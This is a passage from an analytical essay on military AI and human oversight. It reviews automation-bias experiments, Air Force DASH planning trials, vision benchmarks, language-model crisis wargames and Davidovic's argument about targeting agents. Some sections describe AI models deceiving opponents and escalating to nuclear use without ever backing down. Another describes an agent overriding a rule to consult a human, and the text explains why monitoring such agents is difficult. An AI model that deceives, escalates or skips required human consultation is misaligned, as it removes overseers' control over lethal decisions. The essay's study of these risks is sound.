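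Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Those who received a wrong recommendation were less accurate than those who received a correct one. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 40 (p = 0.024).

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than its frequent citation suggests. Students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra report to consider, so their problem may have been harder. The statistical test was designed for paired answers, but different students saw the correct and wrong recommendations. The experiment also compared only two levels of automation: no recommendation and a ranked set.

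Sharkey cites the result against level 3 on his scale, where a person approves a target that the program selects. But the students chose among three ranked options, which is closer to his level 2, so the experiment supports his warning about ranked lists more directly than it supports his rejection of single suggestions.

Cummings and Guerlain used the result to divide the work between software and the operator. Up to 128 missiles might be in the air during a strike, far too many for an operator to check by hand, so software would find the ones with enough fuel and the right warhead. The operator would then choose among them without a recommendation, at least until the designers understood the risk of bias better. In the four-stage model's terms, the software applies rules and the operator supplies knowledge, such as a warning that another target will probably appear soon.

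### Help with information and help with the decision

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested a similar division in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people had to match friendly weapons to enemy targets quickly. One form of automation only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended actions, from a list of options to a single best choice. The automation was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

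Reliable automation made people faster, whether it organised information or recommended decisions. When the automation was right 80 per cent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised information. This was true of all three kinds of recommendation, so offering a list instead of one choice did not remove the problem. At 60 per cent reliability, errors in the information harmed decisions too. Someone with organised data can still notice a foolish recommendation, but not if the data are wrong. The experiment had only 18 participants, so it is better evidence that these differences exist than of how large they are.

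Trained pilots showed a similar pattern. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots with accurate computer advice did better than pilots with none, but those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that show the aircraft's condition rather than what the pilot should do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

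Better software can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more automation bias when a computer was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The deferral rule depends on h, the expected loss from the operator's decision. If engineers measure h while the software is mediocre, it may rise once the software improves, because operators check less carefully.

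### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to identify targets in a simulated drone war. After reminding participants that mistakes could kill children, the researchers showed them eight grey pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion and answered again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile.

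The robot's opinions were random. It agreed half of the time and disagreed half of the time, whatever the correct answer was.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a university laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
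| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box. People who had first seen civilians were somewhat less willing to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies, which would help a little to prevent wrongful strikes.

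Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it made the decisions worse. But it was reasonable for participants to change their answers if they believed the robot was good at the task, as many did. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and on those figures it would be the robot in 63 per cent of cases. The participants were wrong to believe in the robot's ability. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but they had no feedback that could correct their belief. An officer who never learns who was in the vehicles hit by past strikes also lacks that feedback.

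The experiment tested memory of symbols, which is very different from recognising a target in live video, and none of the participants were chosen for military expertise. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a drone crew would give way.

### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

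People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people with more knowledge have learned its limits.

The pattern is plausible, but it concerns how often people changed their minds, which isn't always a mistake. In practice rounds, participants identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, which is close to chance, so most had little reason to stick with their first answer. Also, only 25 people reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both factual questions about AI correctly.

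In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those with correct advice. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

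Cadets were apparently no better than the public at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of trials. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which should leave about 260 trials for the cadets, but they report 516. That is close to the number of easier trials with any AI advice. If the 516 include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, many "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer that the AI shared.

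The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but West Point's training may not be the cause. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it can't separate the effect of training from differences in who enters a military academy.

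### Cadets and officers with newer advisers

Advice can also influence judgments that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an assistant for three months in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war, using a five-point scale.

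The assistant first advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, and the share who did so was almost the same with the robot (49 per cent) as with the person (48 per cent). The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again, with 16 returning to their original answer.

Changing one's mind after hearing a new argument isn't necessarily bias, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered three times without advice. Some cadets might have changed their answers anyway, or because they guessed that the researchers expected it. Still, an officer's judgment about acceptable civilian harm may depend partly on which consideration the software mentions last. That would be a problem for any arrangement that gives moral judgments to a person to keep those judgments independent of the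 machine.

Tests with serving personnel have mostly measured speed. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in a US Air Force experiment on battle management, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the AI also hallucinated, presenting false statements as fact. Neither speed nor the number of options shows whether operators would notice those errors, and having 30 times as many options could give them much more to check.

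*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about trusting AI in strategic decisions. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko reports that service members questioned the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Officers who express scepticism in a questionnaire may not stay sceptical during a busy shift, so these surveys can't settle whether they would reject a wrong recommendation.

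The newer work therefore confirms that a machine's advice can sway people with military training, and suggests that they follow plainly wrong advice less often than civilians do. It does not establish how well serving officers catch errors made by a language model, which can support a bad recommendation with a fluent explanation.

### Too much work and too little

People in the advice experiments received one question at a time, but a weapons operator may have to supervise several vehicles at once or watch a screen for hours while nothing happens.

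In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a computer simulation of the new Tomahawk missile. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was happening. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

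Limiting the share of time an operator is busy to 70 per cent is probably more useful than limiting the number of missiles, because some vehicles demand more attention than others. If each decision takes two minutes, an operator reaches that limit at 21 decisions an hour, whether they come from one drone or ten. Other duties also count towards the limit. Cummings had people answer instant messages while they controlled simulated Tomahawks, and some concentrated on the messages and neglected the missiles.

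Too little work also harms attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked British servicemen to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report its rare double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Cummings and colleagues (2013) studied a more realistic case in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time.

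Some participants performed well despite being distracted. Four of the five best were distracted for more than a third of the session, and the second-best switched attention back to the vehicles at regular intervals. Checking back like this works if events are roughly predictable or can wait a minute, which is not the case for a crew defending a ship against missiles.

These problems also affect function allocation. In the drone-flying comparison that Cummings described to the National Academies, supervision helped in normal flight but not in a simulated accident. Cummings also mentioned an approach from Aurora Flight Sciences that gives a robot the dull work and brings in a person when uncertainty is greatest. This is close to what the four-stage model recommends, but the person has to step in at the hardest moment, perhaps after hours of boredom, and work out what has happened before deciding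 what to do.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Adaptive automation** gives operators more help only when they need it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) applies the idea to people who command robots. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tested it on people supervising simulated air and ground vehicles. The computer tracked how many changes on the display each person noticed, and switched on automatic target recognition if the person missed too many. People noticed more changes and reported less workload with this adaptive help than when target recognition was always on, and both arrangements were better than working without it. However, the extra help arrives when operators have the least time to check it, so adaptive automation could make automation bias worse.

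**Showing the computer's confidence** helped in a simulator study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which 30 flight instructors used an aid for detecting ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half, who also saw its confidence in each case, had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

General labels are less useful. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, but this changed the public's willingness to switch by less than two percentage points. The labels had a larger effect on the West Point cadets, who switched after 8.5 per cent of the recommendations with the better label and 4.6 per cent of those with the worse one. Kahn and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told, but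 the advice was right or wrong at random under both labels, so the labels gave them no information about its quality. A confidence display on a weapon would mislead operators in the same way if the software's confidence were badly calibrated.

**Making people commit to an answer first** should encourage them to think before seeing the computer's advice. Participants in Holbrook's, Horowitz's and Kahn's experiments all answered first, yet many still changed correct answers to wrong ones. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so committing may still have prevented some errors. Holbrook and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Their methods included requiring a first answer, making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. People disliked the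 designs that helped most, and a weapons crew under attack may not have time for any of them.

**Holding people accountable** also has some support. Cummings (2006) describes a flight simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. Cummings worries that weapons software weakens this accountability by creating a "moral buffer" that lets operators feel the computer is responsible for the killing. She suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people often make less effort in groups. This conflicts with the common idea of having a second person check the first. She also notes that researchers know little about how responsibility shifts when one member of the group is a computer.

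Training is the easiest remedy for armed forces to adopt, and the West Point result is encouraging. But Cummings found that earlier evidence on training conflicted, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from case studies that interfaces contribute to bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Training probably works best alongside a display that makes errors easy to find, since operators who know about automation bias still need a way to check the advice.

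### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Most of these experiments used advice that was wrong far more often than a military would tolerate. A computer that is wrong half of the time lets researchers observe many errors in an afternoon, but a fielded system might be wrong once in 50 recommendations. Crews could come to trust such a system more than laboratory participants trusted theirs. They might also learn over several months when the system fails, which participants can't do in 12 rounds.

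Danger could change the results in either direction, because a frightened crew might accept the computer's first answer or might ignore the computer and act on what it already believes. Real crews are also under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation and not from any individual's bias. An experiment on people sitting alone at a screen can't detect mistakes of this kind.

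The aircraft and drone experiments also did not test for omission errors, in which a person overlooks a target that the software failed to flag, because they showed participants every target. Operators in a real headquarters may have information that the participants lacked, which would help them catch errors if they had time to use it.

Militaries could learn more by hiding known errors among the software's recommendations in ordinary exercises, much as airport security agencies insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. The test would have to be long, because if an operator reviews 100 recommendations a day and one in 50 is wrong, observing the response to 50 errors takes 25 working days. Raising the error rate would shorten the exercise, but operators would soon learn to distrust the software, and the exercise would no longer measure how they behave when the software is nearly always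 right.

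## Tests of AI on the harder stages of military reasoning

Operators often miss mistakes in the software they supervise, but this matters less if the software makes very few. In 2017 Cummings assigned knowledge-based and expert reasoning to people partly because no autonomous system in operation could do either. AI has improved greatly since then, but how much this should change the division of work depends on whether the task is to recognise what is there, plan what could be done, or judge what should be done.

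### Perception

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested the image-recognition software of the time on computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus and a fire engine, rotated into unusual positions. The software recognised the objects when they were upright but misclassified about 97 per cent of their possible poses. It also labelled a real photograph of an overturned school bus as a snowplough, with 92 per cent confidence. The 97 per cent figure includes many angles from which people don't normally see a bus, so it is not an error rate for everyday pictures. But vehicles in a war zone are often tipped over, burnt or half buried, and software with this weakness would be dangerous there.

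Current models are far better. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and measured how often a model answered all four correctly. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent.

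Much of that drop probably comes from small error rates adding up. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each of four questions right would get all four right about 89 per cent of the time. The stricter measure is still more useful for a weapon, because a weapon has to be right repeatedly. If a drone's software examines 1,000 objects on a patrol and gets 3 per cent wrong, it makes 30 mistakes.

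Visual questions accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. These failures differ from the case of the truck whose passengers nobody can see, because the answers to these questions are in the pictures and people find them easily. The failures may also be temporary, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

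Two other tests from November 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best of eight models solved only 65.6 per cent of 2,876 visual questions, even with three tries at each. In *FlowBench* (2026), leading models beat people at judging distances and positions in real scenes. On questions such as how many objects are near a given point, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 85.6 per cent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough.

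The choice of questions explains much of the contradiction. *HumanSightBench* includes only questions that people can solve, so people were almost certain to outscore the AI. *FlowBench* has no such filter, and its questions involve imagining how a scene changes when something moves, which people do rather badly. People were right 84 per cent of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged, but only 68.5 per cent of the time when it changed the answer. On questions about which objects are nearer, every human error was the answer that had been correct before the movement. An operator could make the same mistake about a convoy that has moved since the last clear picture.

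None of these tests used military images or images altered to deceive the viewer. They also used large models that run in data centres, whereas a drone with a jammed link has to use a model its own processor can run, usually a smaller and weaker one.

An AI system that scores well in one place may not score well in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on data from many landscapes. If engineers test it only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, they may make it worse in the tropics without finding out. The example is hypothetical, but the rapid loss of performance outside familiar conditions is well documented.

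A designer in 2026 therefore can't assume that a person will see more in a picture than a machine will. The designer has to test both on pictures from the place where the weapon will operate, including pictures where someone has tried to hide something.

### Planning: the Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and AI directly on military planning in a series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In each round, several companies and a team of military programmers have up to two weeks to write software for one part of the battle managers' job. In Las Vegas, the battle managers then use the software in a simulated battle.

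| Round | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted against an object | Team with software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Software's error rate about equal to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | Recommendations 16 times faster | 30 times as many | Error rate about equal to people's; one company's tool about 70% valid |
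| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write complete plans of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | More than people produced | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

The Air Force ran and scored these experiments itself. Its cross-functional team for the Advanced Battle Management System, the programme the software is meant to serve, was in charge. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators, and the Air Force kept the companies anonymous. Most of the published figures come from the team's leaders, often in articles by Deb Henley, an Air Force public-affairs writer. The figures may well be accurate, but nobody outside the Air Force can check what it counted as "viable".

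Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that, in the first round, battle managers worked through one scenario without the new software and then faced similar ones with it. This gave them some practice before they got the software. Although practice could explain a small improvement, it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

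In the second round, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). That is roughly 300 options per problem, and an operator who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes per problem. People took about 16 minutes to write three plans of their own, so checking every option would cancel the time saved. The tools ranked the options, so operators mostly judged the ones the software had put at the top.

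Some of the options were wrong in ways that were hard to notice. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said the tools had sometimes failed to allow for the weather when choosing a sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. A tired operator would reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but might well approve the wrong type of missile. The programmers had only two weeks, and the Air Force estimated that a single correction would have raised one tool's validity from about 70 per cent to over 90.

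The most striking result came in the third round, when people from the American, Canadian and British forces wrote viable plans 48 per cent of the time and the best tool did so 97 per cent of the time (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 2026). The comparison favoured the software in several ways, most of which Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). It measured the best of several tools against the human participants in general. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also tidied every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

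The result is still meaningful despite these advantages. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, and the organisers put the people under time pressure because real battle managers work under it. Unlike the software, the people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The software was probably much better at handling an unfamiliar problem with a lot of written data and little time.

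But the problem was mainly complex and only slightly uncertain. The documents included tables giving the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. In a real war, the enemy may have recently changed its jammers, which would make the tables wrong. Planning from accurate tables is more like playing draughts than like deciding about the truck with unknown passengers. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that software can combine many known facts into a plan, but much weaker evidence that it can plan when facts are missing.

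The subtle errors in the second round concerned the weather, which the simulation for the third round couldn't fully represent. Organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The rise to 97 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the programmers had fixed the earlier problem. Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but the software was working from data that people had already verified.

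Writing the plan is also only one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. If software did all 13 with nobody correcting it, and each step had an independent 97 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only 67 per cent of the time. In May 2026 the Air Force began to join the steps. Its experiment, which Henley describes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*, linked one tool that recommends actions, one that picks weapons and one that adds supporting forces. A captain said the tool let a team finish five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), that early trends again showed much faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way.

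Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* reports that Ohlund wants future rounds to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would come much closer to Cummings's upper stages, but they would be harder to score because the evaluators would first have to agree on what a good answer looks like.

### Mathematics and war

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that machines can now reason at an expert level. Kelly and colleagues mention two results from 2026. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Nobody can make progress on open problems like these by following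 a known procedure. Cummings's 2017 statement about the upper two stages therefore no longer describes what AI can do.

It doesn't follow that AI can decide whom to attack. A mathematician can let a model produce a thousand failed proofs, because the checker rejects them and one correct proof is enough, but an officer with one missile and one approaching lorry needs the first answer to be right. Kelly and colleagues scored their exam in two ways that correspond to these situations. The top five models were right at least once in four tries on every family of questions, but right every time on only 85.8 per cent of families.

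Checking a model's answers also makes the model easier to improve. When a proof fails, the developers know it failed and can train the next version on the result. If nobody learns the outcome of a strike, the developers cannot use it to train the model, and the officer cannot learn from it.

A further difficulty is that opponents, unlike mathematical problems, adapt. Soldiers who discover that the enemy's software looks for gun barrels will cover their guns and fix drainpipes to farm lorries as decoys. The software's past accuracy then becomes a poor guide to its future accuracy. The same trick can fool people, but a person who hears about the decoys over the radio can allow for them at once. A modern language model could do so too if someone told it about them.

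### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models' judgment against opponents by having the models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries, choosing each day from a list of actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. When a model simulated a discussion among several players, the players hardly argued.

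Those models are now very old. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what the other side believed and sometimes announced intentions that they did not plan to follow. This is an advance, because deceiving an opponent requires some understanding of how the opponent sees the situation. But the models were also willing to use nuclear weapons, and none ever accommodated the opponent or withdrew, even when losing badly; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

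These games are better evidence of how models behave than of how well they judge. Escalation is sometimes the right choice, and nobody can replay a war to find out whether it was. The instructions and the list of available actions can also change what a model does, and a model may treat the exercise as only a game, as human players sometimes do. Still, a government that wants a machine to show restraint has good reason to worry about a model that never backs down.

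The games also test decisions made by national leaders rather than decisions about individual targets. A weapon rarely has to choose between negotiation and nuclear war, but its small decisions can have large consequences. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A person might make the same mistake, but a border guard may know that the neighbours fire warning shots every week. The system can take this into account only if somebody has given it that information or it has a record of earlier incidents.

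### How far the boundary has moved

In the four-stage model, an officer handled the case of the lorry with something under its tarpaulin, and software assisted. Current AI could do much more of the officer's work. It could suggest what the object might be, search the earlier footage, compare the lorry's route with the positions of known guns, and recommend waiting for a better view. It could probably do all this faster than the officer, and sometimes better.

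A machine that reasons better still can't see through a tarpaulin, so in that respect the boundary between human and machine decisions hasn't moved. The case for leaving a decision to an officer still rests on what else the officer knows and who should answer for the result, but it now also depends on whether anybody can check the machine's answer before the weapon hits. A designer can therefore give a machine an unfamiliar task if another program or a person can easily test the result, for example by confirming that an aircraft has enough fuel for a proposed route. Even a task that looks simple may need to stay with a person if nobody can test the result and an enemy has a reason to falsify the evidence.

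This gives machines a good deal more than Cummings's diagram did. Her own view has moved in the opposite direction.

### Should generative AI have any control over weapons?

Cummings once wanted militaries to use autonomous weapons that had proved better than people. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she now argues that governments and other organisations should ban generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, whether on board or remotely. Generative AI systems, such as language models, produce new text, images or plans. She considers them inherently unreliable and unsuitable wherever people could die. The ban would last until researchers could model and predict their hallucinations.

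The strength of this argument is that a hallucination gives the operator no warning. A broken sensor may return no data or an impossible value, but a false sentence in an intelligence summary looks like a true one. If nobody knows when such errors will occur, operators can't decide which answers to check, and an average error rate doesn't help much in judging a particular strike. The deferral rule has the same weakness if the machine's confidence is badly calibrated.

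People are unpredictable too. Commanders can't say in advance which identification a tired pilot will get wrong, but militaries use pilots anyway because they can estimate how often it happens. No human operator could meet Cummings's standard if "predict" means foreseeing each individual error. But if it means knowing the error rate under given conditions, careful testing might allow AI to meet the standard for some tasks fairly soon. The comparison with pilots isn't quite fair to Cummings, though, because armies have long experience of how pilots fail, and a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor didn't.

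The condition is also too narrow. The software that chose infrared weapons unsuited to the weather left out a relevant fact, which isn't necessarily a hallucination, so a model that never hallucinated could still make that mistake. The ban wouldn't cover older image-recognition software, which isn't generative but may confuse a bus with a snowplough.

It is also hard to decide what counts as guiding a weapon. The term obviously covers a language model that steers a missile. A model that writes 300 plans for an operator to choose from may have more influence over who dies, but a military could say that it only gives advice. Cummings's wording is broad enough to cover such a model, so a government that wanted to keep its planning tools would probably insist on a narrower reading.

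Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose to regulate weapons by how they behave. Their stricter oversight would apply to any system that needs machine learning to function, carries risks specific to AI (such as performing worse in unfamiliar places), and contributes to decisions about lethal force. It would cover both image classifiers and planning tools, whether or not a person gives final approval. This fits the evidence better than a ban on one kind of software, because several kinds of software made errors in these tests. But the proposal only identifies which systems need scrutiny. Until someone decides how many mistakes are too many, Cummings's ban has the advantage of giving a clear answer.

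### When the machine decides what the person sees

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a person's final decision can become almost meaningless long before anyone removes the person. A ban on generative AI in weapons might still matter, then, if a person always made the final decision. Davidovic is concerned with agents that do data fusion, which combines reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. An agent is a language model that can make a plan, carry it out using other software and sensors, check the results and try again.

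In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent searches the available cameras, finds that three show a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and names a truck. Older software couldn't do this unless somebody had programmed the search in advance. If the commander then orders a strike on the other trucks, the commander has made the final decision, but the hostage's life depends on whether the agent identified the right truck.

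Davidovic thinks that agents take over initiative and interpretation from people. They decide what to look for, which sensor to use, and when to consult a person. They also work out what the commander meant and what conflicting reports mean when taken together. This is worse because agents break a goal into smaller goals and reorder them as conditions change, and because their memory of past events alters how they treat new ones.

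An agent's memory can lead it to break a rule about when to consult a person. Suppose a commander wants the agent to consult someone whenever its confidence is below 97 per cent. Its memory contains a case in which it identified a vehicle correctly although the shade of trees had changed the vehicle's apparent colour, so it accepts 85 per cent and doesn't ask. The agent may be right, since shade could explain the lower figure, or it may have broken the rule for a bad reason. Davidovic points out that an observer would find it hard to tell whether the agent had better information or had made a mistake.

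Davidovic's minimum standard for human judgment, which she deliberately keeps modest, is that a person's judgment must be a key part of the explanation of why a strike happened. She argues that data fusion often explains why one target was hit and another wasn't, so if an agent does the fusion, the explanation lies mainly with the agent.

Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She accepts that people needn't decide at every step, but thinks that an agent which keeps changing its own plan puts too much distance between people's intentions and the outcome. The second is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She answers that the agent processes too much information for anyone to follow, so monitoring it would require another AI, which would have to do its own interpreting.

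The third objection is that an officer still approves the target. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a video that proved the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brought the charge, but the police's omission is the main reason for the mistake. Similarly, an officer who sees only the evidence an agent selected can reason perfectly and still approve the wrong strike.

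The comparison also suggests the best reply to Davidovic. Commanders have always relied on staff to decide which reports to pass on, and this doesn't make a commander's judgment worthless. A good officer can ask to see the original footage, just as a good prosecutor asks whether the suspect has an alibi. Approval is empty when the officer can't get at the evidence or has no time to look. An officer with an hour and access to all three cameras could check the patch of blue and overrule the agent. Davidovic could answer that a staff officer who hides evidence can face a court, while an agent can't. That difference is real, but it concerns responsibility more than whether the officer's judgment affects the outcome.

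Designers can also limit an agent's initiative. Davidovic says that even a written rule about when to call a person would need a language model to interpret it, but she also recommends building some parts of the system that no language model interprets. A separate, simple program could block the release of a weapon until an officer had opened the original footage, regardless of what was in the agent's memory. This would stop the agent from deciding alone that nobody needed to look, though it wouldn't reveal evidence that the agent had failed to collect.

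These replies work best when there is time, but militaries want agents largely because they are fast. If an agent combines thousands of reports and the officer has 30 seconds, access to the original footage helps little, and Davidovic's description is probably accurate. The experiments on operators support her here, since bad information made people's decisions worse even when the software recommended nothing.

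Her argument could lead to a ban, and she concludes that some of these agents can't be used justifiably in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but she thinks a ban is unrealistic. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for agents that help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. That month, its Defense Innovation Unit also announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in ordinary language. It is unclear how far militaries already use such agents for data fusion. For example, there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, which combines sensor data for commanders, is built around a language-model agent.

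Davidovic wants governments to stop treating a person's approval as the main safeguard where it has little effect. They should put more effort into realistic testing, including tests of people and agents working together, and into fixed limits on what an agent may do. They should also decide how far a human judgment can be from a strike and still count. If one AI monitors another, the person in charge of the monitor needs different training from a targeting officer, because that person would judge whether the software was working properly and might not examine any targets during a shift.

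## What real engagements show about human and machine error

Approving the wrong target in a real war can kill people, unlike in an experiment. After a few of the worst mistakes, investigators reviewed recordings and questioned witnesses to establish who knew what, and when. Good records exist for several accidents between 1988 and 2003. The evidence from Gaza, Ukraine and Iran is much thinner, and most of it comes from unnamed sources or from organisations with a reason to defend themselves.

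### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and fighters. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it.

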